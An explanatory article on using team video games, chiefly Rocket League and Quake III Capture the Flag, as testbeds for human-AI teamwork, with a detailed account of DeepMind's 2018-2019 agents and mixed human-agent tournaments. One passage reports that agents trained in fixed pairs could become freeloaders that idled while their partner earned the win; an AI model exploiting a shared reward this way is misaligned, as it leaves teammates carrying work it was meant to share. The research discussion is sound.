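# Team sports games and capture-the-flag shooters as testbeds for human-AI collaboration

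## Team games, AI teammates and the idea of a testbed

Researchers who study how people and AI systems work together run many of their experiments in team video games. Some use sports games, such as Rocket League, which is football played with cars, and EA Sports FC, which simulates ordinary football. Others use shooting games with a Capture the Flag mode, such as Quake III Arena. A computer program fills one or more places in the match, alongside people or against them, and the researchers record the results, how the players behave and what the people think of their partner. The game serves as a *testbed*, a task environment for repeatable experiments on a question that matters outside it. Here the question is how a person and an AI system can cooperate when each depends on the other, whether in a cockpit, a rescue team or a hospital ward.

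### The games and their rules

In Capture the Flag, two teams compete on a map where each has a base containing its flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), which describes agents trained at DeepMind to play the Quake version, gives the full rules. A player picks up the flag at the opposing base by touching it, carries it home and scores a capture by running into their own flag, which must be safe at its base for the capture to count. Players can also tag opponents with a disc-firing gadget. Tagged players return to their own base after a delay (a respawn), and a tagged flag carrier drops the flag on the spot. If a member of the team that owns the dropped flag touches it, it returns to its base immediately. If a member of the other team touches it, that player picks it up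 and can carry it home. A match lasts five minutes, and the team with more captures wins.

A team can score only while its own flag is at home, so when each team holds the other's flag, neither can score and somebody has to hunt down the opposing carrier. A team that only attacks will keep running into this deadlock, so its members have to decide who raids, who guards and who escorts. Computer security has an unrelated contest also called capture the flag, in which competitors break into deliberately vulnerable systems. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) surveys AI tests that draw on it.

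In Rocket League, two teams of cars play in a walled arena with an oversized ball and a goal at each end. The standard competitive match has three cars on each team. The cars can jump and accelerate with a rocket booster, and skilled players can make them fly. A match lasts five minutes on the game clock. Each person drives one car throughout, and the rules assign no positions, so the player furthest back has to recognize that they should defend the goal.

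EA Sports FC, the successor to the FIFA series, simulates eleven-a-side football. In the ordinary mode, one person controls one footballer at a time, usually the one on the ball or the nearest defender, and switches footballers as play moves, while the game's software controls the other ten. In Clubs mode, each person controls the same footballer for the whole match. The relationship between a person and their teammates therefore differs between the two modes. In the ordinary mode, a person can take over any outfield teammate, which isn't possible in Rocket League or Capture the Flag.

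### Cooperation within the team, competition between teams

Radke and Orchard (2023), in *Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics*, use the term "invasion game" for sports such as football, ice hockey and basketball, in which players enter the opponents' territory and can interact anywhere on the playing surface. Players may have positions with their own tasks, but teammates share the goal of winning, and one team's win is the other's loss. Capture the Flag fits this description equally well. Game theorists and AI researchers use the broader term *mixed cooperative-competitive game* for games in which players share one result with their teammates and oppose another team.

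The formal version has few parts. Take two teams, A and B, with *n* players between them. At each moment the game is in some state *s*, which records everything there is to know: positions, speeds, flags or ball, score, time left. Player *i* does not see *s* itself and receives only a private observation *o*ᵢ that depends on it. All players then choose their actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ at the same time, and the game moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). When the match ends, every member of team A receives the same payoff *u*(A), every member of team B receives *u*(B), and

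*u*(A) + *u*(B) = 0.

Scoring a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0 satisfies the equation. Jaderberg and colleagues instead define the agent's goal as maximising the probability that its team wins, with ties broken at random, so the two teams' probabilities add up to one. Subtracting a half from each makes them sum to zero.

A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. The winning probability depends on the policies of everybody in the match, so a policy can't be judged good or bad on its own. A car that always races for the ball may be an excellent partner for someone who hangs back but a terrible one for someone who also races for the ball. Much of the research on AI teammates deals with this dependence.

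Private observations make cooperation within a team hard. If every member saw the whole state and the team could agree on all its moves in advance, it would amount to a single player controlling several bodies. In Capture the Flag, each player has only a first-person view and can't see a teammate behind a wall. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes the same feature in the building game Minecraft and contrasts it with the card game Hanabi, where the rules hide information from the players. EA Sports FC hides much less, because the usual camera shows everyone a large part of the pitch. The private information there is mostly about intention, such as whether a teammate is about to pass or shoot.

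The single shared payoff is an idealisation. A striker with a bonus for goals, or a player who likes to top the scoreboard, wants something besides the win. The model stays roughly accurate as long as these interests don't conflict with the team's goal, but among real players they sometimes do.

### Scripted bots, learning agents and strangers

The oldest kind of computer player in these games is the *scripted bot*, which follows rules written by programmers and does not learn. A rule might make the bot return a dropped flag that is within reach. Quake III Arena has scripted bots at several difficulty levels, and researchers compare newer systems against them.

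*Reinforcement learning* replaces the rules with trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward *r* at each step, and gradually changes its policy so as to collect as much reward as it can expect over the match. In symbols it maximises

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over the many ways a match can go and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The difficulty in a team game is that the reward that really matters, the win, comes once, after thousands of actions. Nothing in it tells the agent which of those actions helped. Developers therefore usually add smaller rewards for events along the way, such as picking up a flag. These are guesses about what leads to winning, and a bad guess teaches bad habits. An agent that earns too much for pick-ups has little reason to stay at home and defend.

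A learning agent also needs others to play with, and *self-play* supplies copies of the agent as opponents and, in team games, as teammates. Copies are easy to provide, and the opponents improve at the same pace as the learner, but Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the basic form of self-play can be unstable. It also has a weakness specific to teams. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, but that guarantee does not extend to teammates. An agent that has only cooperated with copies of itself can come to rely on habits that a new teammate does not share, such as always leaving the left side of the field to the other player. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that agents trained together often achieve good team performance in ways that make them perform poorly with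 teammates they have never met.

The opposite skill, cooperating well with a teammate one has never met or trained with, is called *ad hoc teamwork*. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests whether language models have this skill, traces the problem to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, and Peter Stone and colleagues later posed it as a formal challenge. As Mirsky and colleagues describe it, the agent cannot arrange roles or practise with its teammates beforehand and cannot control how they behave, but they all want the common task to succeed. Their example is drop-in football, a spontaneous match among strangers, in which a newcomer notices that one player is fast, supposes that this person would make a good striker, and plays accordingly.

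Many ad hoc agents do something similar with explicit probabilities. The designer gives the agent a set of possible teammate types, each with its own way of choosing actions. During the match, the agent raises the probability of the types that would have produced the behaviour it sees, and it chooses actions to suit the most likely partners. This works well when the real teammate resembles one of the types, but people often don't. Joint training with each future human partner is seldom possible, so a first match between a person and an AI agent is an ad hoc problem for both.

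### Teammates and tools

A *human-AI team* consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that depend on each other's work and pursue a common goal. Some authors call this a "human-autonomy team". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses "autonomy" only for systems that operate without human intervention, in contrast to automation, which depends on outside control.

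The definition is hard to apply in practice. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments, all from papers that use the term human-AI teaming, by the kind of team involved. In 18 of them, the person's job was to accept or reject a recommendation from the AI. In one of these, a guard used facial recognition to decide whom to let into a building. The software in that arrangement is a teammate only in a loose sense. The sample also included three experiments in Rocket League, where the person and the AI did the same job, scoring goals. Two of these paired one person with one AI, and the third used teams of three with either one or two AIs.

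The literature that Hughes and Habli review distinguishes a teammate from a tool mainly by interdependence and duration. Each member's results depend on what the others do, and people form teams on purpose and expect them to last beyond a single exchange. Some definitions require much more, including roles that adapt as the work proceeds, two-way communication, a shared understanding of the situation, and trust. Many game-playing agents would not meet these stricter definitions. The DeepMind agents, for example, could not communicate with anyone outside the game environment. The looser definition, centred on interdependence, fits the game studies better, though it also counts some very simple partners as teammates, such as a scripted bot that guards the goal while a person attacks.

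In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) adopt a scale of interdependence from workplace research. The lowest level is pooled work, as in a call centre, where each person works alone and the team's output is the sum of what they produce. Next come sequential work, as on an assembly line, and reciprocal work, which involves give and take between neighbours. At the highest level, every member may need to deal with every other. A game of Capture the Flag can fall almost anywhere on this scale, so setting an experiment in a team game does not by itself show that the participants worked as a team. Two players who run separate raids and ignore each other are doing pooled work, while a carrier and an escort who adjust to each other's every turn are near the top of the scale.

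### Testbeds and benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of scored problems used to rank systems. Rankings have been useful in AI, but they don't show why one system beats another or whether it would do so elsewhere. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2011) examined the use of benchmarks to compare planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They ran 13 versions of seven planners on about two thousand benchmark problems. All the planners were sensitive to changes as trivial as the order of a problem's conditions, and all but one did better on the kind of problem their developers had used while building them. Howe and Dahlman recommended that researchers state in advance what they expect and why, then choose problems to test those expectations. They also suggested going back to testbeds, where a user can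 make up new problems and others can repeat the trial.

Whether a game is a benchmark or a testbed depends on how the researcher uses it. A researcher who enters ten agents in a Rocket League tournament and ranks them by wins is using the game as a benchmark. The same game serves as a testbed if the researcher keeps the agent fixed and changes only what the human partner believes about it. The two uses overlap in practice, and NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research, includes creating benchmarking standards among the purposes of testbeds.

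*GameBots* (Kaminka, Veloso and colleagues, 2002) turned a commercial game into a testbed. It extended the shooter Unreal Tournament, whose modes include Capture the Flag, so that any outside program could connect to it over a network. The game server sends the program what its character senses, and the program sends back what the character should do. People join the same match through the ordinary game, so humans and programs play on nearly equal terms. GameBots prescribed no single task, so researchers could change the maps, the rules and the characters' abilities. The designers already listed teamwork between humans and machines among its uses.

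The right testbed depends on the research question. Asiala and colleagues, who were looking for a testbed for the company Sonalysts, compare candidates by how interdependent the team members are, how sophisticated an agent the environment can support, and how relevant its task is to the setting where the results will be applied. They think basic research, for example on what leads people to trust an agent as a teammate, needs only moderate relevance if the other two are high. A trial of a particular product for a particular job needs all three to be high. Only interdependence has an established measure, a pair of questionnaires. Raters who used them agreed well and gave higher scores to tasks designed to need more teamwork. Asiala and colleagues found no such measure for relevance, so a researcher who claims that a game resembles a cockpit or a rescue mission has to justify the comparison.

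## Why researchers choose sports games and capture-the-flag shooters

For decades, chess was the standard game for measuring progress in AI. Researchers could have two programs play each other and use ratings to track how much stronger programs became each year. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kitano, Asada and colleagues argued in *RoboCup* that football should be the next standard problem, and the first RoboCup competition, for teams of robots and teams of simulated players, took place in Nagoya, also in 1997. People did not play in it, but the later case for using team video games also starts from a comparison with chess.

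### From chess to team video games

Kitano and colleagues compared chess and football on five points. A chess position stays the same until somebody moves, the players take turns, both see the whole board, a program receives the position as exact symbols, and one player controls all the pieces of a colour. On a football field, the situation changes constantly, everyone acts at once, each player gets incomplete information, sensors such as cameras supply that information, and every player decides alone. Teammates may also have different roles and can communicate only a little. Earlier test problems for groups of agents, such as a pursuit game in which several hunters close in on their prey, seemed simple by comparison. Kitano and colleagues conceded that a football-playing robot would have no great economic value in itself. Their model was the Apollo programme, which brought little direct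 economic return but gave American industry valuable technology.

Laird and VanLent (2001), in *Human-Level AI's Killer Application*, made a similar case for commercial computer games. They argued that the games' worlds and characters had become complex and realistic enough for researchers to work towards human-level AI in small steps. They also described the roles that such an AI could fill in each genre of game.

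GameBots, the extension of Unreal Tournament, addressed a practical limitation of RoboCup's simulator, which offered only football. With GameBots, researchers can create new tasks without replacing the software that connects their agents to the game. Kaminka and colleagues also supplied tools for recording what agents do, and they replaced the game's violent graphics with wizards who tag each other with wands. Players of the commercial game had already made many extra maps and modifications, which researchers could use for free.

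Radke and Orchard, one of whom worked for the Chicago Blackhawks ice hockey team, draw on real sport to recommend invasion games to AI researchers. In these games the players mingle and what each one achieves depends on everyone else, whereas baseball consists of repeated, separate episodes that suit ordinary statistics. Invasion games also offer an enclosed, structured setting and plentiful data. Tracking systems in the top football, ice hockey and basketball leagues record every player's position several times a second, typically producing millions of data points per game.

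Kaminka and colleagues designed GameBots for matches that include both people and programs. The arguments for RoboCup concern all-machine teams, and those for invasion games concern all-human teams, so they support only the claim that such matches are useful for studying teamwork. Whether the matches are also useful for studying teams of people and AI depends on properties that can be checked separately.

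### A teammate and an opponent at once

Chess has an opponent but no teammate, while Hanabi and Overcooked, two other games that researchers often use, have teammates but no opponent. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints so they can lay the cards in the right order. Asiala and colleagues describe a widely used research version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players deliver as many soups as they can before the clock runs out. For each one, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and fetch a dish to serve it in.

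| | Chess | Hanabi | Overcooked (research version) | Capture the Flag, Rocket League |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden from a player | Nothing on the board | Their own cards | Little besides the partner's intentions | Whatever is out of view, and everyone's intentions |
| Timing | Turns | Turns | Real time | Real time |
| Result | Win, draw or loss | Points | Soups delivered | Captures or goals, compared with the other team's |

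In team sports games and capture-the-flag shooters, opponents may notice a team's routine and block it, so teammates have to keep adjusting to each other. Military units and security teams also face adversaries, while hospital staff face emergencies but no opponent who studies their habits. In a cooperative cooking game, two players can repeat a working routine until time runs out because nobody is trying to stop them.

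An opponent also makes the result harder to interpret. The score in Capture the Flag depends on how well the teammates cooperate, how well each of them aims and steers, and how good the other team is. A player with excellent aim can win matches while ignoring their teammates. Hanabi doesn't reward quick reflexes, and its score depends largely on whether the players understand each other's hints. This makes it better for studying mutual understanding in isolation. Competitive team games are better suited to testing whether cooperation holds up when opponents try to disrupt it.

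### Who attacks and who defends

*RoboCup*'s early organisers wanted teams that could rearrange themselves during a match. *The RoboCup Synthetic Agent Challenge 97*, by Kitano, Tambe and colleagues, explains that three defenders and eight forwards might work best against one opponent, while another might call for a different arrangement. It also points out that a pass requires both players to coordinate. If the passer plays the ball to the receiver's left, the receiver has to move left at the same moment. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) recommends Rocket League partly because players continually switch between attacking, receiving and defending as play moves. Players switch roles less in EA Sports FC, because the formation gives each footballer a position before kick-off.

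An invented example shows what goes wrong when two players fail to divide the roles. In a match of two against two, each player either attacks or defends. The numbers are made up, and they give the chance that the team wins:

| | Partner attacks | Partner defends |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent attacks** | 45% | 60% |
| **Agent defends** | 60% | 40% |

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a partner that always defends. The agent wins 60% of the time when it attacks and 40% when it defends, so it learns to attack, which gives the best win rate possible in this game. The developer then pairs it with a person who likes to attack. Both attack, and the team wins 45% of its matches, even though the agent shoots and steers as well as it did in training. The team would have won 60% if the agent had defended, but the agent had never played with an attacking partner, so it never learned to do that.

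An agent that can't tell in advance what its partner will do faces a different calculation. If the partner attacks with probability *q*, the team's winning percentage is

60 − 15*q* when the agent attacks, and 40 + 20*q* when the agent defends.

The two are equal at *q* = 4/7, or about 57%. The agent should attack when *q* is lower than that and defend when it is higher. At the break-even point, either choice wins only about 51% of matches. An agent that watches its partner and takes the other role wins 60% whatever *q* is, provided it recognises the partner's choice in time. Adapting to a partner like this one therefore raises the win rate by nearly nine percentage points at the break-even point.

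The opponents can respond by leaving one player upfield, ready to counter-attack, instead of playing as usual. If the team has a defender, the upfield player achieves little and is missing from the opponents' own defence, so the team's chance of winning rises from 60% to 65%. If the team has two attackers and no defender, the upfield player has an open goal, and the team's chance drops from 45% to 35%. Sensible opponents therefore play as usual until they notice that nobody is defending, and then leave a player upfield. This raises the loss from badly divided roles from 15 percentage points to 25. In Overcooked, two cooks who both run for the onions also lose time, but the kitchen doesn't change in a way that makes them lose more.

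This advantage of team games depends on who the opponents are. A scripted bot that never changes its tactics would leave the loss in the example at 15 points, so an experimenter who used only such bots would underestimate the damage. People who look for weaknesses are a harder test. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional games testers, who could talk freely to each other, play repeatedly against one fixed pair of their Capture the Flag agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents were hard to exploit, but each was partnered with another trained agent, so the trial doesn't show what the testers could have done to a pair made up of an agent and a person.

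Changing an agent's partner is the obvious way to test whether it has only memorised a plan. In 1997, the organisers of RoboCup proposed robustness tests for machine teams that included disabling players, letting the opponents switch strategy and changing teammates in the middle of a game. A team that relied on a memorised plan would play badly under these conditions.

### What players see and how fast they act

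In the RoboCup simulator, a player received information from its sensors every 300 to 500 milliseconds but could send a command every 100 milliseconds, so it acted several times on each increasingly outdated view of the field. People playing Rocket League or Capture the Flag are in much the same position. They seldom have time to discuss who should go for the ball or flag, so they act on what they expect their teammate to do, whereas a Hanabi player can think for a minute about what a hint meant.

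These games are fast and give players only partial information, so they resemble driving, flying and emergency work more than chess does. They also favour machines in ways that have little to do with teamwork. By one measure, the DeepMind agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, while people took 559. The agents succeeded in 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to roughly the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did, so accuracy explained only part of their advantage.

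These gaps existed even though the agents used the same interface as people, receiving the picture on the screen and sending the actions of a simulated gamepad. Their picture was coarser than the one people saw, which may be why they made only 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for people. GameBots instead sent its programs messages about what their characters sensed, so they did not have to find the flag in an image. In both arrangements, the person and the program have the same character and the same legal moves, but different abilities.

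If an agent replaces a person in a team of two and the team starts winning more, the agent may cooperate well or simply aim better. A researcher can separate these explanations by keeping the agent fixed and changing its partner, or by comparing it with a second agent that aims equally well but ignores its teammate. The shared controls make these comparisons possible, but the researcher still has to run them.

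### Scores, matches and players

The game software counts goals and captures, so no judge has to decide which team did better. Kitano and colleagues thought that clear measurement was a major reason for the success of computer chess, and team games share that advantage. But a win or loss gives an agent very little information to learn from, and the comparison agent that DeepMind trained only on wins and losses learned nothing.

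Teamwork is similarly hard for people to judge. Radke and Orchard observe that traditional statistics in invasion games mostly count attacking actions, even for defenders, and measuring what a player contributes away from the ball is still a research problem. In the invented example, the teammate who stays back adds 15 percentage points to the team's chance of winning compared with joining the attack, but may end the match with nothing beside their name on the scoreboard. Researchers can therefore see from an automatic score which team won, but they still have to work out why. Detailed recordings of players' positions and actions help, and video games can supply them cheaply if the publisher allows access.

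Short matches make up for some of this by allowing many repetitions. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needs about 170 matches with each kind of partner to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 45% one. At five minutes a match, the 340 matches take about 28 hours. Full-length football matches would take 510 hours. Matches played by the same person tend to resemble each other, so a real experiment would need more matches, spread over many participants.

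Software can play many more matches than people can. DeepMind's agents were still refining their internal picture of the game after about 200,000 training matches, which would take almost two years if played one after another. DeepMind ran thousands of them in parallel. No group of volunteers could supply that much practice, which is one reason agents learn mainly by playing with other agents and meet people only at the end. Researchers can also restart a simulated match from exactly the same position with the same agent, although a human player will remember the previous attempt.

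Popular games also make it easier to recruit skilled participants. Asiala and colleagues warn that until people have basic competence, their clumsy play can hide any effect of the experiment. A game with a large following avoids this problem because recruits already know how to play. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* gives this as a reason for using Minecraft and notes that in games with few players, participants are still learning the basics during the early trials. Rocket League and EA Sports FC also have large followings, and EA Sports FC has professionals whom researchers can interview. However, experienced players bring habits from years of playing with other people, and they may differ from the nurses or pilots that someone later wants to apply the results to.

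### What researchers asked for in 2023

Before the company Sonalysts looked for a testbed, it asked researchers in the field what a task environment should offer. *Results of Researcher Knowledge Elicitation Survey* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company invited 19 people from universities and government laboratories. Eleven answered at least part of the survey and eight finished it. With eight answers on a scale from 1 to 5, one person can move an average by as much as half a point, so small differences between the ratings mean little.

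The respondents agreed most strongly about recording data. Recording teammates' communication and recording task outcomes each averaged 4.78, and recording how the team coordinates averaged 4.44. Respondents also wanted easy control over a task's difficulty and over how uncertain the situation is, at 4.43 each. Among the features of the task itself, opportunities to practise and assess coordination, from preparation through to later adjustments, had the highest average, 4.18. In their written answers, a few people asked for adversaries, and two of them asked for realistic warfighting scenarios.

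Team games meet some of these wishes better than others. They supply opponents, and researchers can adjust the difficulty partly by varying the opponents' strength. They also record outcomes automatically. But the respondents wanted both speech and text chat, and an agent like DeepMind's can do neither. Five of the eight respondents who named a maximum team size wanted room for more than nine members, while most of the Rocket League and Capture the Flag studies had two or three on a side.

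One respondent asked for tasks that allow teamwork without forcing it, so that researchers can see both good and bad teamwork. Rocket League and Capture the Flag fit that description well, since teammates can ignore each other and still score. Other researchers would count this as a flaw, since a study of teamwork needs some teamwork.

Most survey respondents expected to study military personnel, and many described military tasks. Yet they disagreed widely about whether the task must match the structure of military operations. One wrote that surface resemblance mattered less than the right level of complexity. Another thought it pointless to build an environment before choosing the real job it should represent.

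### The charge of convenience

A sceptic can say that researchers choose video games because they are cheap, already available and popular with students, and only afterwards look for reasons why the games resemble the workplaces they care about. A review by Hughes and Habli gives this view some support. Of the 54 experiments it covered, 17 took place in commercial games, and the most common arrangement was one person and one AI trying to win a game.

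Several survey respondents had advised Sonalysts to use an existing testbed, and Asiala and colleagues searched for one using eight criteria that covered cost, data, agents and the task itself. Of the ten environments they reviewed under the heading of commercial games, six were Overcooked! 2 or research games modelled on it, two used Minecraft, and none was a sports game or a Capture the Flag shooter. Sonalysts wanted teams of at least four with flexible roles, which helps to explain the choice. Still, it started with a list of requirements and did not choose a sports game, so the properties in this section don't favour sports games for every purpose.

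Defenders of games can answer that convenience has scientific value. Cheap matches allow larger samples, other laboratories can repeat the experiment, and experienced players produce less noisy data. But commercial games aren't always convenient, because their owners set the licence terms and decide what data researchers can get. Overcooked! 2 has no interface for outside agents, so one group of researchers had to run a Wizard of Oz study, in which people secretly played the part of the AI.

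The defenders' better argument is that games can make mental demands similar to those of real settings. Asiala and colleagues call this psychological fidelity and distinguish it from physical fidelity, which means looking like the real setting. A game that looks nothing like a cockpit can still require people to divide their attention and keep track of a changing situation. Hughes and Habli make a similar comparison by sorting tasks by type. In their classification, scoring goals with an AI teammate and flying an aircraft with one both combine choosing among known options, solving open-ended problems and controlling movement.

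Those categories are broad, and Hughes and Habli themselves doubt that findings carry over between teams with different structures. Two Rocket League players can swap roles at any moment, whereas a surgeon and an anaesthetist can't. Choosing a game for convenience doesn't weaken a study of how strangers divide attack and defence, because the game contains that problem in full. It is more of a problem for a study of whether a doctor will trust a diagnostic program, because nothing in a five-minute match requires a player to judge advice on a subject they know well and answer for the consequences.

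## Tournaments mixing people and trained agents in Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned the game entirely from each other, then played in a tournament that randomly put people and agents on the same teams. The study came out as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Science* in May 2019. It is outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but still worth describing in full because the same agents served as both teammates and opponents of people, who weren't told which players were agents.

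### Thirty agents trained together

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once, each with its own neural network. Before each training match, the software chose a map, picked one agent at random, added three others of similar skill, and randomly split the four into two teams of two. Indoor maps were mazes of rooms and corridors, randomly generated for each match. Outdoor maps were drawn from about a thousand hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. The maps varied so much that memorising the way to a flag in one match helped little in the next.

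Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image 15 times a second and each time chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, making 4,500 decisions in a five-minute match. Each agent trained for about 450,000 matches, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play.

The software chose co-players with a probability that followed a bell curve centred on an even match. Compared with an equally skilled candidate, it was about 0.6 times as likely to pick one whom the first agent would beat 67% of the time, and only 0.14 times as likely to pick one whom the first agent would beat 83% of the time. Agents learn more from close matches because a predictable result carries little information. But by the end of training, the agents had practised mostly with partners about as good as themselves, and their human partners would be much weaker.

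Agents also trained with a new partner in each match so that they couldn't count on somebody else to do the work. Jaderberg has said that when the researchers trained agents in fixed pairs, one of the two could turn into a freeloader that sat in a corner and did nothing, because its partner's captures still earned it the win.

### Rewards for thirteen events

Agents learn little from a reward that comes only when they win at the end of a match, because future rewards are discounted. The agents used a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step. At 15 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for 47% of its value, one ten seconds away for 22%, and one thirty seconds away for about 1%. At the start of a match, a win five minutes later is worth practically nothing. The agents therefore needed rewards within a few seconds of the actions that earned them.

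Quake III Arena already awards points for some events. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguished 13 events, and the game's default points for them look like this:

| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures a flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picks up a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags a flag carrier | 2 | not counted | 0 (the agent is the carrier) |
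| Tags someone without a flag | 1 | not counted | 0 (the agent is the one tagged) |

An agent trained on these points earns a little for tagging and for returning flags, but it receives no direct penalty when the opponents capture a flag. Rather than adjust the points by hand, the designers gave each agent a table **w** that converts each of the 13 events into a reward or a penalty, and let the agent find its own values for the table.

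Two objectives work together. In the inner one, the table stays fixed and the agent changes its policy π to collect as much reward as it can:

*J*ᵢₙₙₑᵣ(π | **w**) = E[*w*(ρ₀) + γ*w*(ρ₁) + γ²*w*(ρ₂) + …],

where ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on stand for the game points at each step, and the average runs over maps, co-players and the chance element in everyone's actions. In the outer one, the table itself changes, along with settings φ such as the speed of learning:

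*J*ₒᵤₜₑᵣ(**w**, φ) = P(the agent's team wins).

Jaderberg and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning for the inner objective and *population-based training*, a form of artificial evolution, for the outer one. Periodically, the software compared an agent with another member of the population, using their ratings to estimate how two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. If the first agent was clearly weaker, it copied the second's network, reward table and settings. Each inherited number had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%, and the agent played at least a thousand matches before the next change. Mutations that helped agents win spread through the population.

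As published, the rule is that an agent copies another if its estimated probability of winning against it is below 70%. Taken literally, this would make even equal agents copy each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep mind gets software agents to work together* interprets the rule as applying when an agent's chances of winning are less than 70% as high as the other agent's, which is at least workable.

Early in training, the agents evolved a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents also began defending their home base more often, because guarding a flag becomes worthwhile only after an agent knows how to fetch one.

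Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in their announcement, *Capture the Flag*, that the agents learned everything from one signal per match, whether their team had won. This is a slight overstatement, because the designers chose whether each event initially counted as a reward or a penalty. A capture by the agent's own team began as a reward of random size and a capture by the opponents as a penalty of random size, so evolution only had to find the relative sizes.

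### Fast and slow memory

The agent's network had two recurrent parts, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The fast part updated at every step. The slow part updated once every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every third of a second to every 1.3 seconds, and evolution tuned the interval. From the slow part came a forecast, in the form of a probability distribution P over an internal variable *z* that shaped the agent's next actions. The fast part produced its own distribution Q over the same variable, using the latest picture. Training maximised, in simplified form,

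E[*R*] − *D*(Q ‖ P),

where *R* is the discounted reward still to come and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. Departing from the forecast has a cost, so the agent tends to carry on with what it was doing unless something new makes a change worthwhile. A separate memory module let it store and recall earlier experience. After exploring an unfamiliar maze, the agent mostly recalled moments at the entrances to the two bases.

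The best evidence that this memory helped with teamwork comes from fetch, a variant of the game with one pair of agents and no opponents. None of the pairs had trained on it. Pairs of the full agent scored 37 captures per match, pairs without the slow part scored 23, and pairs of Quake's scripted bots scored 14.

Part of the gain may simply be better navigation, but the rules also allow players to divide the work. There is only one flag to fetch, and it reappears at the far base as soon as somebody captures it. If the trip between the bases takes *T* seconds, a lone player needs 2*T* seconds to go out and back for each capture. If one partner waits at the far base while the other carries the flag home, the waiting partner can set off as soon as the flag reappears. At equal running speed, the pair then scores every *T* seconds, doubling the lone player's score. A relay could therefore explain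 the increase from 23 to 37, a factor of 1.6, and Jaderberg and colleagues report that the full agent had learned a coordination strategy that the reduced versions lacked. Kotaku Australia described the same tactic in the ordinary game, with one player racing to the enemy base while the other carried the flag home.

The relay is useful for an agent playing with strangers because anyone who carries flags home will benefit from a partner waiting at the other end of the map, whether or not the agent understands what that person intends.

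Midway through training, the agents very often followed a teammate who carried the flag. They later mostly stopped, which the announcement attributes to their learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Jaderberg and colleagues also sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types of behaviour and compared how often people and agents showed each one. The agents played most like people after 200,000 matches, less than halfway through their training. After that, they grew stronger and less like human players. This hardly matters on a team made up only of agents, but a human teammate has to anticipate what an agent will do.

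### Forty people in random teams

The 40 participants, who all had experience with first-person games, came in five groups of eight. Each person read the rules, played two practice games against mid-level scripted bots and then played seven matches in random teams. Their teammates and opponents could be other people, fully trained agents or agents without the slow memory. The participants did not know which of these they were playing with or against, and were not allowed to talk to each other. All matches took place on indoor maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen before.

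Pairs of agents beat pairs of people by an average of 16 captures a game, or about one every 19 seconds. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time.

Slashdot quotes a report in The Verge that gives a 74% win probability for teams of agents, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. The human figures make sense as averages over a tournament in which people often played alongside an agent or against other people. They can't be the chances of beating two agents, which were far lower.

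Jaderberg and colleagues interpret the 5% as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met, including people. It shows at least that the agents' play did not break down when they had a human partner. How much more it shows depends on how well a mixed team should have done given its two members' skill, which the ratings discussed below help estimate.

The sample also limits the answer. Forty people playing seven matches each gives at most 280 matches, spread over many combinations of teammates and opponents. If the 5% stood for two wins in forty, the true rate could be between about 1% and 17%. The ban on talking kept the comparison fair, since the agents could not talk either, but it took away people's usual way of organising a team.

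### Reactions, aim and preferred routes

To find out how much the agents owed to their faster reactions and better aim, DeepMind tested several handicaps.

In the first tests, the researchers discarded some of the trained agents' tags, which lowered their accuracy or lengthened the time they needed to make a successful tag. When accuracy was cut from 80% to 40%, below the human level, the agents' win rate against scripted bots fell from 100% to 90%. Slowing successful tags to 375 milliseconds did not change the win rate, but slowing them to 448 milliseconds reduced it to 85%. Even then, the agents were faster than people, who took 627 milliseconds on average. The agents had not trained with the handicap and might have done better if they had.

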